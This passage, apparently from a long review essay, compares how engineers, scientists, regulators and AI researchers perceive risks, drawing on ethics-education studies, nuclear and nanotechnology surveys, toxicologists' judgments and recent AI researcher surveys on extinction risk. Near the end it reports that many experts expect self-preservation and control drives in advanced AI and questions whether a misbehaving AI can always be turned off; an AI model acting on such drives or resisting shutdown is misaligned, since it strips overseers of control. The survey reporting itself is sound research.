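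The two groups also attended college at different times. Cech's students had graduated by 2010, whereas the later group was in college during the 2016 US election and a period of intense argument about race. Howland and colleagues think this may explain why promoting racial understanding became more important to their students. If so, the decline among Cech's students is probably not a fixed effect of studying engineering.

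Howland and colleagues asked students to rate the importance of seven considerations in engineering work. Health and safety came first in every survey, technical considerations second and ethical ones third, while social considerations always came last. If these priorities carry over into AI development, engineers would probably pay more attention to a robot that could crush a hand than to a hiring model that rejects older applicants. Howland and colleagues caution that "social" was a vague item, which may have lowered its rank.

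Neither study followed students in other subjects. This is a serious gap, because social responsibility attitudes may stagnate or decline among college students in general. *The impact of community engagement on undergraduate social responsibility attitudes* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports this from earlier research. If history students show the same decline of a quarter of a standard deviation, Cech measured an effect of attending college or getting older, rather than of engineering training. Howland and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which engineering students were less committed to social action than students in other fields. But that difference might predate college, and Cech's argument depends on a steeper decline among engineering students than among others.

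Another study may help address the narrow range of students in Cech's sample. In *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, Wilson and Bowen (2025) planned to put Cech's questions to engineering students on five California State University campuses every year from autumn 2025. Students in Cech's sample came from families with an average income of about $99,000. In the California system, half of undergraduates receive Pell grants, US government aid for students from poorer families, and only about a fifth of students are white. The study could show whether class or ethnicity affects the decline, though a student who started in 2025 won't finish a four-year degree until 2029. In the survey, students also read a summary of their college's links to military contractors and say what they think of them, which might influence their answers to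 Cech's questions a year later.

In *Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, Frye and Streiner (2026) put Cech's three career questions to 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, China and the Netherlands. American students gave the highest ratings on all three and Dutch students the lowest. Country predicted ratings better than gender did, and women gave clearly higher ratings than men only on the question about professional and ethical responsibilities. The country differences may partly reflect the universities, since nearly all the Americans attended the University of Pittsburgh and all the Dutch students attended Delft. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Even so, a laboratory that recruits from many countries may be hiring people who started out with different ideas of an engineer's responsibilities.

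The same survey suggests that how a college teaches ethics matters. Students who had encountered ethics in their regular technical classes gave higher ratings on all three questions, while taking a general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference. Frye and Streiner surveyed each student only once, so they can't show that the teaching caused the higher ratings.

### Students who may go on to build AI

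A civil engineer's training is an imperfect guide to a machine-learning researcher's, and the studies closest to AI cover attitudes more than how training changes them. One of these, listed in the same repository as *Learning to prioritize the public good*, a study of working engineers, interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university. Most were deeply concerned about AI's ethical and public welfare issues, but most also felt unprepared to handle them at work. They said their courses often left out AI ethics or treated it as a "soft skill". These students had evidently noticed that AI carries risks, at least when an interviewer asked about it.

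According to Cech and Goldenkoff, about a third of the students in an ongoing project seemed apathetic towards ethics training and called ethics classes "just a box to check off". One said that an engineer's job is to design a thing and tell people how to use it, and that misuse is not the engineer's concern. This student could clearly imagine misuse but saw it as somebody else's responsibility, much like Veblen's factory owner, who considers harm to the town none of his business.

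Students' attitudes may also be a poor guide to their actions. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, makes this point and argues for comparing the two. It also cites a finding that most AI developers now say ethics is central to their work. If students who sincerely believe this turn down jobs at companies they distrust, those companies' staff will become more alike, even if nobody's attitudes change.

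### Whether engineers who care notice more

*Learning to prioritize the public good* comes closer to measuring noticing, because it surveyed a representative sample of practising US engineers about their own workplaces. Engineers who had learned about their public welfare responsibilities in engineering classes were more likely than others to say they had noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on an issue that concerned them. Training at work or through professional societies had comparatively little effect, and nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had any. Goldenkoff and Cech report that more than a quarter of the over 500 engineers surveyed had encountered an ethical situation at work that concerned them.

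This is the best sign in this research that education might affect what engineers notice. But it relies on engineers' memories, and two people who saw the same event may disagree about whether it was an ethical issue. Training could help an engineer spot problems she would have missed, or just give her a name for ones she would have spotted anyway. Engineers who care more about ethics may also remember their training better. Only an independent record of the problems in each workplace could separate these explanations.

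For a smaller survey, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech, Finelli and two colleagues recruited 120 engineers online and asked them to imagine working on a phone camera. In one version of the scenario, a supervisor had falsified data about the camera's failure to recognise a full range of skin tones. Other versions involved toxic materials, access for disabled people or sexual harassment on the team. Engineers with training in public welfare responsibility were less likely to call the issue irrelevant to their work and less likely to feel uncomfortable about reporting it. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random but couldn't assign the training, so trained and untrained engineers may have differed in other ways. Everyone also learned of the problem from the scenario, so the survey tested what engineers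 would do after somebody had noticed it.

A story Cech told in her NSPE interview shows why concern for the public may not be enough. A computer science graduate student told her that his lab was designing facial recognition software to help autistic children learn to read facial expressions. When some high school students from a lower-income area visited and tried the software on their own faces, several couldn't get it to work. One of them said that it didn't work on black people, and he was right. Everyone in the lab was white, and nobody had thought to test it on anyone with darker skin. The story is second-hand, but indifference to public welfare is unlikely to explain a fault in a tool meant to help autistic children.

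## How scientists and engineers in different fields rate the same hazard

To find out whether engineers judge danger differently from other people with scientific training, researchers have to compare how several professions rate the same hazard. They have done this for chemicals and nuclear power since around 1990, and later for nanotechnology. They nearly always name the hazards and ask people to rate them, so the results show risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious a person judges a hazard to be, rather than which hazards people notice.

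### Nuclear power and its waste

For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science around 1990 in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear sites. They received 1,011 replies from physicists, biologists, engineers and other scientists. They also surveyed the general public, business people, state legislators and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Sixty-five percent of the public thought that transporting nuclear waste carried "extreme" risk or "a lot" of it, compared with 37% of business people and 28% of scientists. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear work for the US government, paid for the study.

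Scientists' lower ratings seem to reflect less worry about nuclear waste in particular rather than a relaxed attitude to danger in general. The survey asked how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste and from six other hazards, including handguns, saccharin and downhill skiing. On a ten-point scale, scientists and business people both gave radioactive waste about 7.7, and the public gave it 8.5. Scientists gave the other six hazards an average of 5.1, almost the same as the public's 5.2. Business people gave those six an average of 4.6, so they apparently wanted less government action on hazards in general. The public answered by telephone and the others on paper, which may have affected the scores a little.

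Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared scientists from different fields within what appears to be the same sample of 1,011. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. So some of the disagreement may have been about what risks people should have to accept rather than how likely a leak was.

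Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government rated nuclear risks higher than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. This could be because their jobs shaped their views or because they chose jobs that fit views they already held.

In a later article with the psychologist Paul Slovic, *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that women scientists saw substantially more nuclear risk than men. Gender and field had additive effects, so a woman in the life sciences would tend to give higher ratings than a man in her field or a woman in physics. This study also sampled association members in Colorado and New Mexico and probably used the same survey, so the three publications are best counted as one piece of evidence.

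People can rate a hazard low even when they understand the danger. In *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste*, Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1997) asked 138 nuclear experts, 330 politicians and several samples of the public in Sweden how long radioactive waste could injure people and how deep in bedrock it should be buried. The experts thought the most dangerous waste would stay harmful for about 20,000 years, while the average answers from politicians and the public were 2,000 years or less. Yet the experts accepted a shallower repository than the public wanted. Although they knew more about the physical danger, they worried less about it, apparently because they trusted the people and methods that would contain the waste.

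A single question about how risky nuclear waste is would have mixed these two judgments, and a single question about AI risk could do the same. A developer might believe that a model could do serious damage and still rate the risk low because she trusts her company's safeguards. She has noticed the risk, so anyone who wants to change her mind will have to argue about the safeguards.

### Nanomaterials, from the laboratory to the regulator

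Nanotechnology works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Very small particles react more readily than larger pieces of the same substance, and some can enter cells and build up in the body. In the industry's early years, toxicity data were scarce, so experts had to rely heavily on judgment.

In *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues report a 2010 survey that asked 404 American and Canadian experts to weigh nanotechnology's overall benefits against its risks. They sampled upstream experts, who create nanomaterials, separately from two downstream groups: scientists who study effects on health, safety and the environment, and government staff who assess and regulate the risks.

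| | Nano-scientists and engineers | Health and safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 180 | 121 | 103 |
| Men | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| Benefits greatly exceed risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits greatly or somewhat exceed risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |

Beaudrie and colleagues read the "don't know" answers as a rough sign of confidence. On that reading, the people who made the materials were the surest about them. But regulators spent only about a third of their working time on nanotechnology, compared with nearly two-thirds for the nano-scientists, so some regulators may have known less. "Don't know" may also have been the most accurate answer for a material that had been through few safety tests.

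The experts then rated 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics, fuel additives or factory air, from "almost no risk" to "high risk". For every situation, nano-scientists gave the lowest average rating and regulators the highest. The gap was widest for exposure at work. But all three groups ranked the situations in a similar order, with computer chips lowest. They disagreed mainly about how large the risks were, as the weak form of the claim about developers predicts. Under the strong form, nano-scientists might have rated a few situations far lower than the other groups did and agreed with them about the rest.

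To find out what explained the gap, Beaudrie and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They combined the 14 ratings into one index and added possible explanations in six steps. In the table, zero means no difference in risk ratings from the comparison group, and an asterisk marks a difference too large to attribute to chance at the usual 5% level.

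| Factors added at each step | Health and safety scientists v. nano-scientists | Regulators v. nano-scientists | Women v. men | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | 0.14* | 0.22* | | 3.9% |
| Gender, education, year of degree | 0.08 | 0.18* | 0.16* | 7.4% |
| Field and employer | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15* | 7.9% |
| Views on how new the risks are | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12* | 16.9% |
| Attitudes to regulation | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 24.6% |
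| Ratings of other technologies | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 39.3% |

The difference between the nano-scientists and the health and safety scientists disappeared after the first set of controls, which included gender. The regulators' difference remained after those controls but disappeared when field and employer were added. Even before any controls, group membership explained less than 4% of the variation, so most of the disagreement was between individuals in the same group.

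Beaudrie and colleagues conclude that the differences came from the attitudes typical of each group, rather than from group membership itself. But the regression doesn't show that a person's job is unimportant. Government employed 97% of the regulators and 8% of the nano-scientists, so controlling for employer nearly removes the regulators from the comparison. Controlling for attitudes could also hide an effect of the job. A regulator who spends years watching voluntary safety schemes fail may come to favour stricter rules and, as a result, see more risk. Alternatively, she may have become a regulator because she already favoured strict rules.

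The three groups did not differ in how they rated ten other technologies, including nuclear plants, pesticides and vaccines. Nano-scientists rated nanotechnology as less risky than their ratings of the other technologies would predict, and regulators rated it as more risky. As in New Mexico, the specialists' lower ratings were confined to one technology. This is some evidence against the idea that upstream work attracts people who are generally unafraid of technology, but it doesn't rule out that nanotechnology attracts people who already like it.

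The response rate was also low, especially among nano-scientists (16%). Beaudrie and colleagues attribute this to out-of-date addresses, but nano-scientists with no interest in risk may well have ignored the invitation.

### How the two sides reason

Mikael Johansson, an anthropologist, spent a year among nano-scientists in Gothenburg in 2003 and 2004, and a later year in California with nano-scientists and toxicologists, who study how substances harm living things. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) describes his observations and the 103 interviews he conducted. Both groups followed much the same safety rules in the laboratory. They wore gloves and coats because good scientists follow protocol, even though the protocols were designed for larger particles and might not stop smaller ones. The groups differed only when Johansson asked them about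 risk.

Most of the upstream scientists, who were mainly electrical engineers and physicists, didn't discuss the hazards of nanomaterials or seem bothered by them. One said of safety, "I trust the administration to take care of that." Many spoke of the materials with affection, and one compared them to babies that need educating. Johansson first heard a scientist suggest that carbon nanotubes might be dangerous, because they resemble asbestos fibres, at a 2004 conference that Sweden's research council organised to get nanotechnologists thinking about ethics. At the time, scientists who made nanotubes in the lab wore no protective gear.

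The toxicologists saw the harm directly, in dying cells. One showed Johansson a microscope image of nanoclay, a common ingredient in paint and toothpaste. It looked smooth until the toxicologist zoomed in far enough to reveal needles. "Looking at this under a microscope always scares me," said the toxicologist, who now wore a mask because of the image. But they disliked sweeping claims too. Some became angry when people asked whether nanomaterials are dangerous, since the answer depends on the material, its dose, its size and its shape.

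Johansson and Boholm also summarise earlier interviews by Powell, which found the same split, with upstream scientists playing risk down and downstream scientists stressing it. Powell thought upstream scientists saw their role in society as a source of innovation, while downstream scientists saw theirs as guarding public health. This is close to Sjöberg's distinction between Promoters and Protectors. In Powell's interviews, as in the later survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, scientists' views of the risk depended largely on whether they thought of nanomaterials as new. For example, a chemist who sees nano-silver as ordinary silver in small pieces will assume that existing safety rules cover it.

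This fieldwork comes closer than the surveys to showing what people notice, because Johansson heard what scientists talked about over lunch as well as their answers to his questions. It suggests that many upstream scientists gave the hazards little thought, and their training may have contributed. Johansson and Boholm cite the ethnographer Emily York, who found that nanoengineers' courses presented nanotoxicology as a separate science and concluded that nanoengineers therefore regard risk assessment as somebody else's subject. This resembles Cech's technical/social dualism, except that the subject nanoengineers leave to others is itself technical.

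Two things weaken the comparison. Johansson interviewed all his toxicologists in California in 2009, after several years of public argument about nanomaterials, but most of his upstream scientists in Gothenburg in 2003 and 2004, so some of the contrast may come from the date. The toxicologists also had lapses of their own. One machine required gloves for handling samples and bare hands for typing, so they wore a single glove and called the technique "the Michael Jackson". But they needed both hands to change the samples, which brought the bare one close to the particles. According to Johansson and Boholm, the toxicologist using the technique hadn't considered this.

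### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists are a better test than nuclear scientists of how a scientist's role affects risk ratings, because they share a discipline but work for chemical companies, universities and governments. *Intuitive toxicology* (Slovic, Malmfors and Neil, 1992) surveyed members of the US Society of Toxicology and found differences between these three groups. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar survey of the British Toxicology Society in 1994, in which 312 of the 857 members surveyed replied.

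Two of the questions were about animal tests. One was whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The other was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical causes cancer in people.

| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
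| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |

In Britain, company toxicologists generally trusted animal tests more than academics did. When a test found cancer, the share of company toxicologists who trusted the result was 22 percentage points lower, while the share of academics hardly changed. One possible explanation is that company scientists discount results that would cost their employers money. This may be the best evidence in any of these surveys that scientists' roles affect how they judge risk.

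Another plausible explanation is experience. Toxicologists often give animals enormous doses, and 86% of those in the British survey agreed that some of the resulting cancers come from effects that occur only at such doses. People who assess chemicals for a living may know this better than academics, who had done less of that work. British government toxicologists fit this explanation, since they had no products to sell and their agreement still fell by 15 points. In the American survey, however, government scientists sided with the academics.

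The ratings of individual hazards are just as hard to interpret. Academics were considerably more likely than company toxicologists to rate workplace chemicals and prescription drugs as moderate or high risks. But they also gave higher ratings to alcohol and suntanning, in which a chemical company has no obvious stake. That looks more like a difference in general outlook, perhaps one that people already had when they chose an employer. Women, who gave higher ratings in many categories, also made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the company scientists. Slovic and colleagues say that separating these causes would take further research.

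The British survey also gave every toxicologist the same summary of four cancer studies, on male and female rats and mice, without naming the chemical. An official American panel had already graded the evidence, and only eight of the 312 toxicologists agreed with the panel on all four studies. Those who rated everyday hazards as riskier were slightly more likely to call the chemical a probable human carcinogen. The correlation was 0.14, so general attitudes to risk accounted for only about 2% of the variation in their judgments.

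### The white male effect

Women gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards in the British survey. The general public shows a similar gap, which in the United States is also related to race. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, a national survey that James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published in 1994, found that white men saw less risk than white women and people of other races did. Researchers call this the white male effect. The name is slightly misleading, because roughly 30% of the white men, who rated risks very low, produced most of the effect. These men also tended to have more education and money than other respondents, more conservative politics and more trust in authorities.

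The studies of scientists are strong evidence against the idea that women and minorities see more risk because they know less science and fear what they don't understand. Women with the same kind of training as their male colleagues still saw more nuclear risk, and Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found that differences in training did not explain the gap.

Another explanation is that white men own, run and profit from more technology, and are less likely to live near its waste. If so, a science degree shouldn't narrow the gap much, since a woman who becomes a physicist may still feel less protected than her male colleagues. This resembles Harding's argument that people's position in society affects what they see, and it would make the gap a reasonable response to different circumstances.

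Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2007. They argued that people play down dangers when admitting them would discredit activities that give their group its standing. For example, a man who admires industry and enterprise has more to lose from the news that a factory is poisoning a river. If they are right, values matter more than gender or race, and the effect should shrink when researchers control for values.

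Surveys of scientists give conflicting evidence on whether attitudes explain the gap between women's and men's risk ratings. In the nanotechnology survey, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when Beaudrie and colleagues added views about the risks' novelty and about regulation to their regression, and to 0.02 when they added ratings of other technologies. But in the nuclear study, attitudes to nature, technology and the ethics of imposing risk did not explain the gap. The results may differ because the two surveys measured different attitudes. Neither the nanotechnology regression nor the British breakdown included race, so they show a gender gap, not specifically the white male effect.

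*Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists and found that ratings varied with profession but not with gender. However, only about 42 of the 125 respondents were women, and the physicians were the 5% who replied to a questionnaire included in a newsletter.

Controlling for gender, education and year of degree reduced the difference in ratings between regulators and nano-scientists from 0.22 to 0.18, about a fifth. It reduced the smaller difference between health and safety scientists and nano-scientists by over two-fifths. If those proportions are roughly right, recruiting more women into nanotechnology would bring nano-scientists' ratings somewhat closer to those of the other two groups, but most of their difference from regulators would remain.

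### When the makers worry more than the public

Although the upstream experts gave lower ratings, a technology's makers sometimes worry more than the public about some of its risks. For *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 363 leading American nano-scientists and 1,015 members of the public identically worded questions. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007) reports that 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about new forms of pollution, while over 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about harm to human health.

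The public was more worried than the scientists about the other five risks in the survey: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, an arms race, use by terrorists and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried only about what the materials might do to bodies and the environment. Engineering students in the study by Howland and colleagues had similar priorities, ranking health and safety first and social considerations last. The split also fits the suggestion, drawn from MacKenzie's work, that inside knowledge helps makers question how a technology behaves but helps them less with its social consequences.

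These results are compatible with the survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, because nano-scientists can worry more than the public about toxicity and less than toxicologists do. The public had also heard very little. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists and officials had been arguing for some time about the lack of safety research, while newspapers and television mostly ignored it. The public's lower concern about pollution therefore reflects a lack of information rather than a blind spot. Scheufele told Nanowerk, in *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007), that the scientists were saying "we don't know", not claiming to have found problems.

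Knowing more about a technology doesn't affect everyone's worries in the same way, either. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) describes the "familiarity hypothesis" that public support for nanotechnology will grow as people learn about it. Polls had found that people who claimed to know a lot about it were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Johansson's toxicologists knew far more than the poll respondents, and they started wearing masks because of what they had learned.

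### Whether the lower rating is a mistake

When two groups rate the same hazard differently, the gap shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and both could be. Critics of engineers often treat a low risk rating as a failure of perception, and it may be one, but sometimes the group with the lower rating has the better argument. Toxicologists, for example, rate most chemical hazards lower than the public does, partly because they think about dose, whereas many members of the public assume that any exposure to a cancer-causing chemical will probably lead to cancer.

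Some researchers doubt that experts and the public rate risks as differently as is usually claimed. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine existing studies that compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits known to be associated with lower risk ratings. If a sample of nuclear experts consists mainly of well-paid men, for example, any gap between their ratings and the public's partly reflects sex and income.

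This criticism is weaker for comparisons among scientists, whose education and income vary less, but it still applies. In the survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, nine in ten of the nano-scientists were men, compared with about six in ten of the health and safety scientists. After the regression controlled for gender, education and year of degree, the remaining difference between the two groups' risk ratings could have been due to chance.

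Judging which group is right requires a hazard whose true size is known. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared how life insurance underwriters and university students judged causes of death, for which statistics exist. Both groups ranked the causes by likelihood quite well. The underwriters, whose job is to price the risk of death, were only slightly more accurate overall, according to Krewski and colleagues. Wright and colleagues questioned the common-sense assumption that expert risk assessors are better than lay people at judging how large a risk is.

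No such statistics existed for nanotubes in 2010, and none could exist for waste that will be dangerous for 20,000 years. Of the nano-scientists, 61% thought the benefits greatly exceeded the risks, compared with 28% of the regulators, and nobody can yet tell whether either group was right. The nano-scientists may have been too fond of their materials, and the regulators may have come to expect too much harm because their job is to consider what might go wrong.

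## What surveys of AI researchers and developers show

AI researchers are far more positive about AI than the public is, but the two groups have much the same worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on a survey answered in the summer of 2024 by 4,260 people who had recently written AI papers. It found that 87% of them thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in an official 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

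When picking harms from a list, AI researchers and the British public both put disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was fewer social interactions. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they looked at UK researchers separately.

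The shared choices suggest that researchers and the public give similar priority to the best-known harms, which is some evidence against the weak form of the claim about developers. But the surveys supplied the list of harms, so they don't show that either group would have thought of them unaided.

Pew Research Center found sharper disagreements in its 2024 survey, which asked AI experts and American adults how concerned they were about particular problems.

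| Extremely or very concerned about | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

The identical 55% is notable because critics often accuse the field of overlooking bias. It shows that experts take the problem as seriously as other people do once it is widely known. But it can't show who would have noticed the problem first, because researchers and journalists had already been writing about biased AI for years by 2024.

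The gap on jobs is the widest in the table. The public also worried more than scientists about job losses in the nanotechnology surveys, and engineering students similarly ranked social considerations last. Experts may worry less because they know more about what AI can't yet do. They also have less to fear, or think they do, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

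AI scientists can be optimistic about AI and still see its risks. Luye Bao and two colleagues (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, 40.9% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the people closest to AI are the most uncertain about it, as MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts. However, they didn't separately survey executives or committed customers, who should be the most certain under that theory.

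### What researchers name without a list

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This comes closer to measuring what researchers notice, because they had to supply the worry themselves. The team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table gives a selection.

| Worry | Share of answers |
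|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

Over half of Pew's experts were highly worried about bias, but under 5% of these researchers named it. Most of that difference probably comes from the question, which let each researcher write down only one worry. Those who didn't name bias may still have noticed it. The British public wasn't asked this question, so there is no comparison group.

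Worse customer service, the public's fourth choice from the list, has no category of its own among the researchers' answers. People who build chatbots could overlook this everyday nuisance because they seldom have to use one to dispute a refund. But few people anywhere would call it their greatest fear about AI, so its absence is weak evidence of a blind spot.

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users do with AI, including malicious use, overuse and uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some sign here of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. The engineering student who thought misuse was somebody else's problem took much the same view. But two-thirds of the researchers in the same survey thought that whoever builds an AI system should be responsible for what it does in the world, which is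 evidence against such a division.

Interviews allow follow-up questions, unlike a free-text box in a survey. For *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025), a team from the Technical University of Munich and Google interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe about privacy. The interviewers asked what privacy risks the developers saw before showing them five categories of risk to rank by urgency. However, they had emailed everyone the interview questions beforehand "so that the participants felt prepared", so the first answers weren't fully spontaneous.

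The developers disagreed widely. Random ranking would have given each of the five categories an average rank of about 3, and the averages ranged from 2.72, for misuse such as deepfakes, to 3.28, for attacks that extract private data from a model. Seven developers ranked misuse first and five ranked it last. Seven also raised risks outside these categories, such as bias and reliance on other companies' services. This is weak evidence that developers don't all share one outlook, which matters because, as in the calculation with ten reviewers, a gap does the most damage when everyone has the same one.

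A low ranking can be misleading, because some developers had noticed the risk but were relying on something to contain it. Some put a risk near the bottom because they thought a solution already existed. One ranked data management as the least urgent partly because companies know how to do it. Others discounted attacks that take unusual skill. The Swedish nuclear experts similarly accepted a shallower repository for waste they knew to be dangerous.

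Klymenko and colleagues also cite two less reassuring studies. Boenisch and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found low awareness of security and privacy risks. Lee and colleagues found that teams building AI products were often unaware of the privacy threats particular to AI. Both findings concern whether practitioners notice risks rather than how they rate them. They would point to a blind spot if other people with the same information were more aware of these risks.

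### The dispute over extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that catastrophic scenarios get in the media and in policy. The results of a better-known series of surveys seem to conflict with that view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the methods of that series, which Katja Grace has led since 2016. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median was 10% for one version of the question.

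O'Donovan and colleagues object to how the question is framed. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace answers that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction, and that different wordings produced similar answers.

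Grace in turn criticises O'Donovan's sample, putting its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, out of 99,516 people invited, while the 4% includes only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed (4.3%). The analysis left out about a fifth of the completed surveys.

A low response rate matters most if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent a vague invitation about "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to accept. It also checked the answers of respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from people already worried about extinction. This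 doesn't show that 5% is an accurate forecast, and Grace calls such numbers rough estimates.

The two surveys are compatible because they measured different things. AI Impacts measured how researchers rate the risk of extinction when asked about it, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured how often researchers name it as their greatest worry without being prompted. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud.

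The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives a total of up to 12%, which is more than malicious use, although some answers may be counted twice and not all of them concern catastrophe.

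### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Researchers who rarely think of catastrophic risks may never have read the arguments for them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of a capable system to pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever its main goal is. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

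About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Those who knew the ideas tended to worry more. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk stems from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was fairly weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. The sample included a few professional safety researchers who knew the vocabulary and were much more concerned than everyone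 else, which may have produced part of the correlation.

Field's survey also included an experiment. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and afterwards. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear summary of the argument might have changed them more. But only 87 people continued past the reading, and a few minutes with an excerpt doesn't make someone familiar with a literature.

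People can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. They may have worked this out for themselves or picked it up from films. About 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning, though many of them had presumably been applying it for years.

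A real gap in these experts' reading would mean they lacked information that safety researchers have. That wouldn't count as a blind spot, and it would be easier to fix than one. Most of these experts accepted the general concern, with 77% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Women and men in the field

Male and female AI experts differ more in their excitement about AI than men and women in the general public do. In Pew's survey, 53% of the male experts and 30% of the female experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap among the public was 8 points, but only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, which limited how large the gap could be.

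Among the experts Pew surveyed, women were far more worried than men about misuse of data, bias and inaccurate information, while most of these gender gaps were minimal among the public. Male and female experts were about equally worried about impersonation and job losses. A general tendency for women to see more danger would not produce this pattern. The women may work in different parts of the field, or may have had experiences there that made them doubt how carefully their colleagues handle data. Pew's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

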